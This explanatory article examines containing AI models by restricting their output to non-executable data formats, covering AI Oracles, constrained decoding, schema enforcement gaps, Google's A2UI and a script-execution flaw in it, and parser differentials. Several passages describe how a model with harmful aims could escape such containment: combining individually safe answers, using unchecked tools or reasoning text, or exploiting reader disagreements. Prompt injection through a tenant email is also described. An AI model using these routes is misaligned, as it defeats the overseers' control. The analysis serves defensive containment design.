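# Restricting AI Output to Data Formats That Cannot Be Executed

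## What does it mean to allow a model only data, and why might that contain it?

Restricting an AI model to data formats is a proposed containment measure, meant to limit the harm a model can do without first having to trust it. A language model may send out parameters, records or specifications in a fixed format, but never program code. Its messages go through a data-only channel to a reader, which may be a program, a machine, another model or a person, and the reader acts on them. The rationale is that a model that cannot emit code cannot deliver a dangerous artifact, meaning something usable that does harm when someone runs it, builds it or follows it. Examples include malicious software and harmful designs.

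The idea is older than language models. Philosophers and AI researchers have long discussed whether an "AI box" could limit what a powerful system learns and does. *Guillotine* (2025), a paper on isolating malicious AI systems, traces this debate to I. J. Good's 1966 writing on an "intelligence explosion". Some output has to get through. The philosopher David Chalmers judged a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). One compromise was the Oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) analysed ways of controlling an Oracle, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) then limited its answers to a fixed list. Builders of today's AI agents have arrived at a similar restriction through ordinary software security. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) describes the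 company's format for agent-made screens as "a declarative data format, not executable code".

Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escape brings it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release. Their low-bandwidth Oracle therefore chooses from a list L of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes and no. Designers who want more general answers can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only shorter ones. The reward has to cover one answer at a time, because an Oracle maximizing its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together get it out. Running two Oracles side by side raises the same problem. If the designers trust any message of 5 bits but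 their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, they could ask each Oracle for half the answer, but two messages that are safe alone may not be safe together. The split works only if the designers can verify and reward the first half, and shut that Oracle down, before they run the other.

The other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length but has no incentive to manipulate its readers. It earns a reward only on the rare occasions when people don't see its answer and an automatic system scores it against what actually happens. A data-only channel follows the low-bandwidth design, since it restricts what the model can say without changing its motives.

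### When data becomes code

A computer stores both programs and photographs as strings of bytes. Bytes act as code when an interpreter carries out the instructions in them, and as data when a program only stores, compares or displays them. The interpreter can be another program or the processor itself. Before a program can do much with a message, a parser has to turn its characters into structured values, so that the digits 2 and 1 become the number 21 under the name "temperature". A schema formally describes the fields, types and ranges that a message may have. For this message, it might require the temperature to be a whole number between 5 and 30.

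Whether bytes act as data or as code depends on the program that uses them. *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024), a set of lecture notes on software security, points out that input does no damage while a program only passes it along unread, and can cause trouble only once some component parses and uses it. Its standard example is an attack called SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. A website asks for a name and pastes the visitor's answer into a query. The web form handles the answer as data, but the database treats part of it as a command. The database isn't faulty, because it is designed to run queries.

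JSON is the most familiar format for records. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the standard that defines it, describes it as a subset of the programming language JavaScript without assignment and invocation, so a JSON text cannot change a variable or call a function. An ordinary JSON parser only converts the text into values. But most JSON texts are also legal JavaScript, so a programmer can read them with eval() as a shortcut. This function runs any JavaScript it receives, even if the sender was supposed to send only JSON. Bray calls this use of eval() an unacceptable security risk because the text could contain executable code along with the data.

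Operating systems can separate code from data by marking regions of memory as non-executable, which prevents the processor from running anything stored there. The mark does not stop a database or web browser from interpreting the same bytes as commands. Describing a channel as "data only" is therefore incomplete without specifying what hardware or software will read the data.

### Declarative, non-executable and certain to end

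Three properties of a format are easily confused. A declarative format states what is wanted or what is true, without listing steps to carry out. A format is non-executable for a given reader if that reader never treats any part of a message as instructions. A format guarantees termination if the reader finishes processing every permitted message. None of these properties implies either of the others. For example, a list of valve movements for a boiler (open, wait ten minutes, close) always ends, even though it consists of steps that a machine executes.

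SQL is declarative, but database engines still execute it. A query describes the rows that someone wants, and the engine works out the steps. Whether the query is guaranteed to finish depends on the version of SQL. *Advanced SQL*, a University of Tübingen lecture by Grust, explains that SQL without recursion never loops forever, whatever the tables contain. For a table with r rows and c columns, the time needed grows no faster than r^c. *Recursion in SQL & (optional) Datalog* (Salihoğlu, 2025) lists the declarative style of this older SQL as a strength and its lack of Turing-completeness as a limitation. For someone designing a containment channel, that limitation would also be a strength, because a language that is not Turing-complete cannot express every computation that a computer can perform.

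The 1999 edition of the SQL standard added recursion. According to *Compiling Linear Datalog to SQL for Program Analysis* (2026), a recursive query has a base case that supplies the first rows and a recursive case that the engine applies repeatedly to the newest rows. Such a query can list the parts of a product, then the parts of those parts, and so on. Recursion also made SQL Turing-complete. *Cyclic Tag System*, a page on the wiki of the database system PostgreSQL, demonstrates this with a single standard SQL query that runs a very simple universal model of computation. Recursion also removed the guarantee that every query finishes. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a query will "loop indefinitely" if its recursive part never stops returning rows. A more restricted dialect can restore some of that guarantee. According to *Language-Integrated Recursive Queries (Full Version)* (2025), recursive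 queries generate only finite tables if they discard duplicate rows and use only values already present, rather than creating new ones by addition or by joining strings.

A similar change took longer in CSS, the language that describes how a web page looks. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a finding of the web standards body W3C, placed HTML, which describes a page's content, among the plainly descriptive languages and called CSS easily analysed. In an email defending the finding, Berners-Lee (2006) described CSS as a set of declarations about style and denied that it was a general programming language. Twenty years later, Rebane published *x86CSS*, a style sheet that emulates an 8086, an early ancestor of the processors in most of today's computers, and runs a C program compiled to that processor's machine code. The page includes a small script that serves as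 a clock, for stability according to Hackaday's *css now its got your 8086* (2026), but Rebane also built a clock in CSS, so the emulator can run without scripts or mouse input. It depends on conditional statements and custom functions that so far only Chromium-family browsers support. A rule that permits CSS therefore permits different amounts of computation depending on the year and the browser.

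The ability to compute doesn't by itself give a message the ability to act. The emulated processor has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default, and its results appear as changes to a web page. The damage a message can do depends on what its reader controls, so even a message that contains no computation can do a lot of damage if it goes to a reader that controls a furnace.

### From a single number to a specification

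The strictest grade of restriction allows a model to output only parameter values. A language model that sets the heating of an office building, for example, would pick one value, such as a target temperature, and a program written by people would put that value into a fixed place. People decide everything else about the heating.

A looser grade allows records under a schema. The model fills in several named fields, each with its own type and range:

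| Field | Permitted values | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | off, frost protection, economy or comfort | 4 |
| Target temperature | whole degrees Celsius, 5 to 30 | 26 |
| Hours per day | whole hours, 0 to 24 | 25 |
| Note | free text, up to 200 characters | more than 10^395 |

The first three fields together allow 4 × 26 × 25 = 2,600 settings, a little over 11 bits of information. That is more than twice the 5 bits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, and one record a day for a year adds up to about 4,100 bits, or some 500 bytes. The note holds far more, about 1,300 bits per record, even if it is limited to the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard. Most real schemas have a field like it for a comment, a name or a reason.

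The loosest grade allows specifications. The model states a desired result, such as keeping every office between 19 and 22 degrees during working hours with the least gas, and a planning program or an engineer works out how to achieve it. An SQL query is a specification in this sense. The message may be short and contain no steps, but the program or engineer uses it to produce something that was not in the message and that the format's designers may never have considered.

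### The argument in five premises

Part of the case for the measure comes from the theory of computation. *On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. A program might run some other program to its end and only then do harm. Predicting the harm would require predicting whether the other program ever ends, which no general method can do. Because the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, it does not apply to a channel that carries only 2,600 possible messages, which an engineer can in principle examine one by one.

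Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn argue that "less powerful languages are usually easier to secure". They say that one typically cannot tell what a program in a Turing-complete language will do without running it, whereas anybody can write a tool to analyse a simple declarative text. LangSec, a school of security research based on formal language theory, takes a stricter view. It holds that software taking untrusted input can be trustworthy only if its makers define the valid inputs as a formal language and build a recogniser, a program that decides only whether a message belongs to that language. For some complex formats, whether a message belongs is undecidable, so no amount of checking or testing is enough.

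These are reasons to prefer a small format to a large one, but they are not enough to establish containment. A data-only channel can keep a model from causing a given harm only if five conditions hold. In these conditions, a checker is the program that tests each message against the format before the reader gets it.

1. *Everything the model emits fits the format.* This fails if a fifth mode slips past the checker, or if the model has another outlet that nobody thought of, such as a log file that some other program reads.
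2. *The checker and the reader agree on what a message says.* JSON leaves room for disagreement. If a record gives the temperature twice, Bray notes, many programs report only the last value, others report an error, and some return both. A checker could approve one temperature while the boiler receives another.
3. *The message cannot drive the reader out of its intended states.* If the heating controller handles long notes badly, a note could corrupt its memory and leave it running as a weird machine, performing computation that no designer put there.
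4. *The reader does not turn permitted data into commands.* Suppose the building's maintenance software pastes the note into a database query. Every component then works as its makers built it, and the note can still become a command. Poll draws the line between this premise and the one before it: a corrupted memory exploits a bug, an injected command exploits a feature.
5. *No permitted message leads to the harm by its meaning, by what it hides, or by what is later built from it.* Switching the heating off is a valid setting, and in a hard January it bursts the pipes.

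If the first four premises hold, only a permitted message reaches the boiler, and it is read as its designers intended. This helps by replacing an open question about what a model's output might do to a computer with a narrower one about which permitted messages are bad. Engineers can test the first four premises, and sometimes prove them, because they are about software, but the fifth is about the world. Even the 2,600 fixed settings are not already divided into safe and unsafe, since turning the boiler off is harmless in July but can be dangerous in winter. Armstrong and O'Rourke met this difficulty with their lists too. They write that the worst questions for a low-bandwidth Oracle are those where naming an outcome makes it likely, as when a forecast that a share will rise leads investors to buy it. The Oracle then decides the outcome even though its answer is on the approved list.

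How much each premise matters depends on the source of the danger. A model with harmful aims of its own is the hardest case, because it can look for the weakest of the five premises, wait for a good opportunity, and spread an attack over many records. A model without harmful aims can still be misled through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads, such as a tenant's email about a cold office, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The attacker can then influence which record the model sends, and may know a good deal about the software that reads it.

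Containment is harder when the user seeks harm. Premises two to four describe a well-behaved reader, which is what the reader's owner wants in the other two cases. A user who wants a harmful result can supply their own reader, including one that turns permitted data back into code, or can read the message and follow it themselves. Good engineering on the receiving side then protects nobody, and the only protection left is the limit on how much information the format can carry. A single heating record without its note carries 11 bits, which is too little for a usable design.

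## How is a model held to a format, and what does that guarantee?

The first of the five premises is that everything the model outputs fits the format. Developers can describe the format in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or they can run a checker on each finished message. They can also use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing any text that would break the format. Large AI companies now offer this as a standard feature, usually called "structured outputs".

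### Blocking tokens one at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one of them. Constrained decoding limits what that software may draw. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop. With the preparation included, it goes like this:

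1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules about which characters may come next in each.
2. The software updates the state to take account of the text written so far.
3. From the state, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid message. This list is the mask.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again.
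5. It draws a token, adds it to the message and returns to step 2, until the message is complete.

A finite automaton is enough for the heating record. Formats whose parts can nest to any depth need a grammar, because the software has to track how many brackets are still open.

Suppose the model has already written that the mode is economy and must now write the target temperature, which the schema limits to whole degrees from 5 to 30. For simplicity, suppose also that each digit is its own token. The first digit can be 1, 2, 3 or anything from 5 to 9, so the mask blocks 0 and 4. After a 1 or a 2, the next token must be a digit, but it can be any digit. After a 3 it must be 0, and after a 5 or higher the number must end. These rules allow the 26 permitted temperatures and no others. Real tokens often cover several characters, so an engine has to check whether every character in a token fits.

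Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the scaling in step 4 as a division. Let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. The software divides the probability of each permitted token by Z_t, so for a whole message Y of T tokens

P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) if Y is valid, and 0 if it is not.

Z_t is never greater than 1, so the constraint never makes a valid message less likely. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer, provided that the answer fits the format and that the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. For the same reason, it cannot reduce the chance of a wrong or harmful answer that fits the format.

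The extra probability doesn't spread evenly either. Suppose the model would start the temperature with a 2 in 50% of cases, a 1 in 10%, and a 3 or a 4 in 20% each. After a 3, it usually writes a 5, to make 35, and writes a 0 only 10% of the time. Without a mask, the model writes 30 degrees 2% of the time. With the mask, Z is 0.8 at the first digit and 0.1 after the 3, so the probability of 30 degrees rises to 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.1), or 25%. If the developers let the model write freely and threw away the invalid records, 30 degrees would make up only about 3% of the rest. Both methods produce only valid records, but the mask can make a model output a value that it would rarely have chosen.

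### Asking, checking, and who runs the check

Asking a model to follow a format is the weakest way to hold it to one. Geng and colleagues tested a very small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, by giving it a simple instruction, two worked examples and a schema. Without constrained decoding, its output was valid for 90% of a set of function-call schemas but only 13% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields. The wording of the request also matters. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-4o, also without constrained decoding, had an output accuracy of 0% on school maths problems with a plain prompt and 95.2% with an optimized one.

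Larger models and better prompts lower these failure rates, but the rates are irrelevant to containment because they cover only cases where neither harmful aims nor an injected instruction is pushing the model to break the format.

A checker that runs after generation inspects every message, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow the format. It can also enforce rules that are awkward to build into a mask, such as a limit on the total heating hours in a week. However, if a message fails, the model has to write it again, and the first attempt is wasted.

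The checker has to be an ordinary program that the model's text cannot influence. If developers ask the model to review its own record, an injected instruction that changed the record can also change the review. Microsoft advises agent developers to treat a model's own messages as untrusted and validate them. A mask also runs outside the model, in the software that samples the tokens, but only the organization running that software knows whether the mask is on. A company that receives messages from another company's agent sees only the finished text, so it needs its own checker even if the sender promises constrained decoding.

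### How much of a schema do the engines enforce?

A mask enforces only the parts of a schema that the engine supports. JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON records, has dozens of features, and none of the engines Geng and colleagues tested supported all of them. They collected 9,558 schemas from real software and ran most of them through six constrained-decoding engines. The table shows the share of schemas for which the output was valid.

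| Engine | Function calls | GitHub schemas, 30–100 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

The OpenAI and Gemini engines ran with their own companies' models, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. Their low scores come mostly from rejecting schemas. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but it produced valid output for all of those. Outlines often timed out instead.

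Rejecting a schema is inconvenient for developers but safe. Accepting a schema and then enforcing only part of it is worse for containment. Geng and colleagues tested engines for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 test categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid message in 38 categories, Outlines in 8, Llamacpp in 7 and Guidance in 1. They accept that leniency can be a legitimate design if the makers are open about it, since the model may well produce valid output anyway. In a containment channel, though, nothing forces the model to follow the rules that the engine skips.

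Those tests date from January 2025. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists what the company's current engine enforces, and the heating record needs several constraints that are not on the list. The engine does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers or limits on the length of a text, and the service returns an error if a developer sends a schema that contains them. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the range into the field's description, where the model can read it. Some then check the finished record against the original schema. One heating record can therefore rely on all three methods, with a mask for the mode, a request for the temperature and perhaps a check at the end. The developer can strengthen this by listing the 26 permitted temperatures one by one, because the engine does enforce lists of values.

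According to the same documentation, even a value restricted to a list may come back with different capitalization, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. The mode "frost protection" could arrive as "frost Protection". The service reports no error, and a boiler program that compares the text exactly would not recognize the value as one of its four modes. Output can also break the schema when it is cut off at the length limit or when the model refuses the request.

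### What the restriction costs

How masking affects speed depends on the engine. In tests by Geng and colleagues, Llamacpp and Outlines took about twice as long per token as the same model without a mask, roughly 30 milliseconds against 15. Guidance took about 6, because it skips ahead wherever the format allows only one continuation. *When Correct Isn't Usable* found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting on a maths test.

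Researchers disagree more about whether a format makes the answers worse. Geng and colleagues found small gains in accuracy. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Their format included a free text field where the model could reason before it answered.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that format constraints reduced accuracy in models with fewer than three billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a user's own device. On a set of short puzzles, a hard schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%. However, correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The practical loss was smaller than the drop in correct answers suggests, because many of the correct answers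 given without a mask were in broken JSON that no program could use.

Ray's calendar test avoids that complication. A model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar records. Every record was valid with and without the mask, but 91.5% were correct without it and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the duration field. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid record for 180 minutes, which calendar software would have accepted.

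Nguyen and colleagues attribute most such losses to the way the two methods were compared. They tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and output format. Ray's calendar result fits this explanation better than it first appears. If the model's records were already valid without a mask, a mask for exactly that format would have blocked almost nothing and could hardly have changed the answers. The more likely cause is a difference in the prompts, or a mask narrower than the validity test, such as one that allows only one order of fields or one style of spacing.

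Both papers support letting the model reason in free text before the mask restricts its output. Ray calls this "reason free, constrain late". This solves a quality problem but creates a containment problem, because the model produces a long unrestricted text alongside every short restricted record. Some systems also give that text to a second model, which extracts the answer. Even if the final record carries only 11 bits, the second model has read pages of unrestricted text.

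### A2UI, a catalogue of approved parts

Google's A2UI is a commercial example of a data-only channel, designed for agents that run on another company's servers but need to show something on a user's screen. The older solution was to let the agent send a web page with its scripts and to display that page in an isolated frame. With A2UI, the agent sends a description in JSON, and the user's application draws the screen from its own components. Google is building the format into Gemini Enterprise, its product for company agents, and Google Cloud's *A2UI component gallery reference* documents two sets of components for it. The production release is version 0.9.1, and version 1.0 is a release candidate.

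Under the A2UI (2025) specification, an agent describes a screen using a few types of message. To ask a tenant for a temperature, an agent would first send a message that creates a "surface", an empty area on the screen. A second message would list the surface's components, perhaps a line of text, a slider and a button, each with a name that the others can refer to. A third would supply the data, such as a starting value of 20 degrees. The renderer, the part of the application that draws the screen, looks up each component by name and uses the application's own version of it. When the tenant moves the slider, only the application's local copy of the data changes. The agent receives the new value when the tenant presses the button.

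The list of permitted components, called a catalogue, is itself written in JSON Schema. A2UI's *Catalogs* describes a basic catalogue with 18 components, including text, images, sliders and buttons, and 14 functions for tasks such as formatting currency, checking an email address or opening a web link. Companies can write their own catalogues to replace or extend it. The recommended routine is to put the catalogue in the model's prompt, let the model write a message, validate it, and send any errors back for another attempt.

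The designers claim that agents "never" send "raw HTML, CSS, or executable scripts". A2UI's introductory page makes a stronger claim, promising "No code execution risk". Google's announcement said only that the catalogue helps reduce the risk of injection and other vulnerabilities.

The stronger claim turned out to be wrong. NVD's *CVE-2026-10032 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the function that opens web links. A2UI's web library passed the agent's address to the browser without checking its type, and browsers run one type as a script. An agent could attach such an address to a button, and when the user clicked it, the script ran with the host application's access. Lutra Security's *Arbitrary JavaScript Execution via openUrl in @a2ui/web_core* (2026) gives the publication date as August 4, 2026, and the severity as 6.1 out of 10. A2UI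 switches on the basic catalogue by default, so applications were vulnerable with their default settings. The fix, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10032*, makes the function accept only http and https addresses.

In the attack, an approved button passed text to an approved function, which turned the text into a command, so the fourth premise failed. The specification allows links to open only after a user clicks, but the attack relied on the user's click.

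A2UI's documentation describes further limits. A catalogue can include a component that displays small third-party applications, whose content is HTML with scripts. In A2UI's guide, these applications run inside two nested frames so that they cannot reach the host's cookies or stored data. The format is still declarative, but one of its text fields carries a program, so safety depends on the older method of isolation. A2UI's *Defining Your Own Catalog* warns developers not to offer components that can run arbitrary scripts "unless strictly controlled". Developers can also wrap any of their existing components for agents to use, which according to A2UI's project page "places security firmly in the developer's hands".

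The format is also growing, much as SQL and CSS did. In version 0.9.1, functions run only in the user's application, in response to what is on the screen. Version 1.0 also lets an agent call a function in the application directly, if the catalogue marks that function as open to agents. If a component refers to a function the application doesn't have, the renderer no longer has to treat this as a mistake and forwards the call to the agent's server. The new version also allows extensions. Renderers must accept messages with extensions they don't recognize, though they ignore the contents, so an agent can put data of its own choosing there and the message still passes validation.

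### Outlets that the schema does not cover

If the checker implements the schema correctly, every message that passes it belongs to the permitted set. This guarantees the message's syntax, but not that its values are true, as the 180-minute meeting shows, or that acting on them is safe. The guarantee also applies only to text that goes through the checker, and a model in a working product usually has several other ways to send output.

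Tools are the most important of these. An agent that fills in a heating record may also be able to search the web or send an email, and each of those actions is a separate message with its own contents. Anthropic's service has one setting for the format of the model's answer and another, described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, for the inputs to each tool. Developers have to turn on the second setting for each tool individually, for at most 20 tools per request. To keep schemas simple, Anthropic advises them to reserve it for tools where a violation would cause real problems and to rely on the model's "natural adherence" for the rest. That advice is reasonable for reliability but weakens containment, since a model trying to get around the restrictions would pick a tool that nobody thought critical. AWS's *Structured output* describes the same two mechanisms for the models that Amazon hosts.

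Refusals can also break the format. When Claude, Anthropic's model, declines a request for safety reasons, its refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the application receives ordinary prose instead of the record it expected. The service labels these responses as refusals, but the application must check the label before using the text.

Similarly, text around the permitted message may go unchecked. Genkit, a Google framework for building AI applications, can validate A2UI messages against the catalogue, but *Generative UI (A2UI)* explains that it leaves any prose outside those messages alone. This suits a chat application, where people expect to read the agent's comments, but the channel then carries free text as well as data. AG2, another agent framework, treats even the choice of catalogue as advice. If the agent uses one that the user's application does not support, AG2 mentions this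 in the prompt and logs a warning, but "it never blocks output", so the application has to do the blocking.

Developers' own logs can also contain rejected messages. Ray's test software stores the model's raw text with the result of each check, which is good practice because it lets engineers find out why a message failed. But an engineer, a monitoring program or another model may later read the full text of a message that the checker rejected.

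The first premise would be true for the heating system only if its builders closed each of these outlets separately. They could give the model no tools, replace every refusal or incomplete answer with a fixed error code, delete the reasoning text or restrict access to it, and block any program that acts on what it reads from accessing the raw logs.

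## What makes a data format safe to read?

A record can pass its checker and still cause trouble if the machine that acts on it reads a different value from the same text. The second premise rules this out by requiring the checker and the machine to interpret each message the same way. How far engineers can ensure this depends largely on the format, and most of the theory on the problem comes from LangSec.

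*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) laid out the theory, and *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) later condensed it into three requirements. A grammar should define the input a program accepts. The grammar should be as simple as possible. A parser no more powerful than the grammar requires should validate the whole message before any other code uses it.

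In this theory, a language is a set of strings. The permitted temperatures in the heating record form a language of 26 strings, from "5" to "30". A grammar is a finite list of rules that produce the strings of a language.

Under LangSec, the recogniser should finish first because input affects what a program does. According to the call for papers for the field's workshop (LangSec, 2026), any software that processes input is an interpreter, and the input is its program. The characters in a heating note determine how often a loop runs and how much memory the controller reserves, so whoever writes the note has some control over what the controller does.

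### What a program can decide about a format

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by expressive power. Each level of his hierarchy corresponds to a kind of machine just strong enough to recognise the languages at that level. The table shows the levels at which a general procedure can answer two questions that matter for a data-only channel.

| Level | Example | Does a message belong to the format? | Do two parsers accept the same messages? |
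|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | the heating record | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON, nested to any depth | decidable | decidable |
| Context-free in general | rules with nested "if … then … else" | decidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | a packet that states its own length | decidable | undecidable |
| Unrestricted | PDF, which can contain JavaScript | undecidable | undecidable |

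A finite automaton can check JSON syntax unless brackets can nest to any depth, and Bray lets parsers set a maximum depth. *Ultrametric Convergence of Guarded Automata and Applications to Structural Input Validation* (2026) develops this idea as a defence against SQL injection. The method is meant to check nested input in time proportional to the input's length, with a fixed amount of memory.

At the third level, a message can have two structures. In the rule "if the office is occupied then if it is freezing then comfort else economy", the "else" can belong to either condition, so an empty office gets economy mode under one reading and no instruction under the other. Two programs could both accept the rule and heat the building differently. At the last level, a recogniser may run forever on a message that doesn't belong to the format.

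"Undecidable" in the last column means that no single procedure works for every pair of parsers. Engineers may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree.

The positive results also apply only to grammars and the machines built from them, not to arbitrary code. Momot and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. This is a major reason LangSec proponents want programmers to generate parsers from a grammar. Even then, Momot and colleagues concede that the known equivalence procedure for deterministic context-free languages is "hardly practical" for software developers.

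Designers of a containment channel will often make the checker stricter than the reader, and then they also need to know whether the reader accepts everything the checker lets through. Sassaman and colleagues point out that this is undecidable for deterministic context-free grammars, although a program can decide whether two such grammars accept exactly the same inputs. For regular formats, a program can decide both questions.

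### Checks in the wrong place

Programmers often check input piece by piece, wherever the program needs it. LangSec researchers call this shotgun parsing. Suppose the heating controller reads the mode, switches the boiler to comfort, and only then reads the temperature, which is 35. It rejects the record, but the boiler has already changed mode. After enough of these half-processed records, it is hard to tell what state the controller is in.

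The way specifications are written encourages programmers to let applications act on data before checking it fully. Bratus explains in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* that specifications tend to list the sizes and types of fields in tables but describe the relationships between fields in ordinary English. Programmers can generate the size and type checks from the tables, but they leave the relationship checks to the application, which runs them after it has started to act on the data.

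Even a parser with the right design can have unreadable code. The web server Nginx parsed its web traffic with a hand-written finite automaton that had 57 branching statements and 272 single-character cases in about 2,300 lines of code. Momot and colleagues report that it contained an overflow in how it handled a length, which took over ten years to find and was very similar to one that experts had understood in the rival server Apache in 2002.

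Length fields cause much of this trouble. A message that states the length of one of its parts records that length twice, as a number and in the part itself, and the two can disagree. In general this makes the format at least context-sensitive, because the value of one element determines the structure of another. A small maximum length makes the problem manageable in principle. A note of up to 200 characters has only 201 possible lengths, so a finite automaton could have a separate branch for each. In practice, programmers tend to use the stated length and forget to check that it matches the actual one.

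The best-known result is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in 2014. OpenSSL is widely used to encrypt internet traffic, and one of its features lets a computer confirm that the other end of a connection is still there. The computer sends a short text and a number for the text's length, and the other end sends the text back. OpenSSL did not check the number against the text's actual length, so if the number was too large, OpenSSL copied past the end of the text and sent back whatever came next in its memory.

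Momot and colleagues treat Heartbleed as a case of a program processing invalid input, since a request that misstates its length is not a valid message under the protocol. A recogniser would have rejected it. Wallach (2025) notes in *Parsers* that a memory-safe programming language, in which reading beyond the end of a text fails predictably, would also have stopped the attack. The attacker didn't need to run any code on the server, because the server sent the secrets in an ordinary reply.

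JSON avoids the risk of relying on a length field by marking the end of a piece of text with a quotation mark. But a JSON record usually travels inside a web message, which does have a length field.

### Eighteen degrees or thirty-five

Suppose a heating record contains the target temperature twice, first as 18 and then as 35, which is above the permitted maximum of 30. The checker's parser keeps the first value, which is in range, so the checker forwards the record. The boiler's parser keeps the last value, so the boiler heats the offices to 35 degrees. LangSec researchers call such a disagreement a parser differential.

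Neither parser breaks the JSON standard. Bray only recommends that names be unique and calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". A second standard, ECMA-404, is supposed to define the same format, but according to a complaint recorded in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), it "does not require that name strings be unique". The complainant asked for the contradiction to be resolved, and the reviewer rejected the complaint a day later. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the text of ECMA-404, also allows a program to impose its own restrictions, so a parser that refuses repeated names conforms as well.

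JSON parsers differ in which value they return when an object repeats a key. In 2017 the MySQL database kept the first value, according to Hatlen (2017), who asked for a change in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*. The JSON library in Bitcoin's software stores both values but returns only the first, according to *Handling of duplicate keys in JSON*. JavaScript keeps the last value. The package manager Lix does too, and sky1e (2026) complained in *Lix JSON parser silently accepts duplicate object keys* that it discards the others without a warning.

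The people behind JSON have long known about the problem of repeated names. In the blog post *JSON Lesson* (2013), Bray wrote that he had only just learned they were legal, and begged people not to use them. Crockford, in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013), said that in a perfect world the standard would forbid them, but it was too late. He proposed a compromise in which parsers should reject repeated names, and any parser that didn't must take the last value. The 2017 standard contains no such rule.

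Checking the record against a schema may not help, because a validator usually receives the record after a parser has reduced the two temperatures to one. Writing a grammar may not help either. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) warns that a naive grammar can treat a record as a list of name–value pairs, which allows repeated names. If names can be anything, no context-free grammar can enforce uniqueness. But the heating record has only four names, all known in advance, so a finite automaton can track which ones have already appeared.

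The heating system's builders could make the checker reject every repeated name. It would have to check every level of nesting because, according to the Bitcoin discussion, a check on the outer record missed repeats in the records inside it. They could also have the checker discard the original text and write a new record from the values it read, so the boiler receives only one temperature.

A third option is to use the same parser on both sides, which was part of the fix for the Android Master Key flaws. Momot and colleagues describe how Android verified an app's digital signature with one program and installed the app with another. The two programs read the package differently, so an attacker could get Android to verify one set of contents and install another.

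Web security has suffered from the same problem. A browser accepts a site as genuine because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for site owners, has signed the site's name. The authority's software read the full name, but some browsers stopped at the null character, which marks the end of a text in the C programming language. An attacker could therefore request a certificate for a name in his own domain that began with a well-known payment site's name and a null character, and those browsers would accept it as proof that he ran the payment site. Sassaman and colleagues found such cases by giving two programs the same input and comparing the structures the programs built from it.

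Other researchers have since automated this comparison. Poll cites a 2021 study of 16 libraries for reading web addresses, which have two rival specifications. The study found many discrepancies and led to eight entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) mentions a comparison that found 497 discrepancies among four assemblers, which are programs that translate low-level code.

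Comparing parsers can't reveal a mistake that they all make. *VUPER* (2026), which built a verified parser for a compact telecoms format, found four kinds of departure from the standard in every existing parser it tested. A shared mistake satisfies the second premise, because the checker and the reader agree, but it is still dangerous if the designers used the written standard to decide which messages were safe.

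### How many flaws come from reading input?

*What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) sorts ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 by root cause. Going by the article's headings, two came from programs that acted on invalid input. One of these was in networking software, more than 20 years old, that runs in hundreds of millions of devices. Its code set the size of a memory area from a length given in one part of a message and filled the area with data from another part, so a false length made the data overflow.

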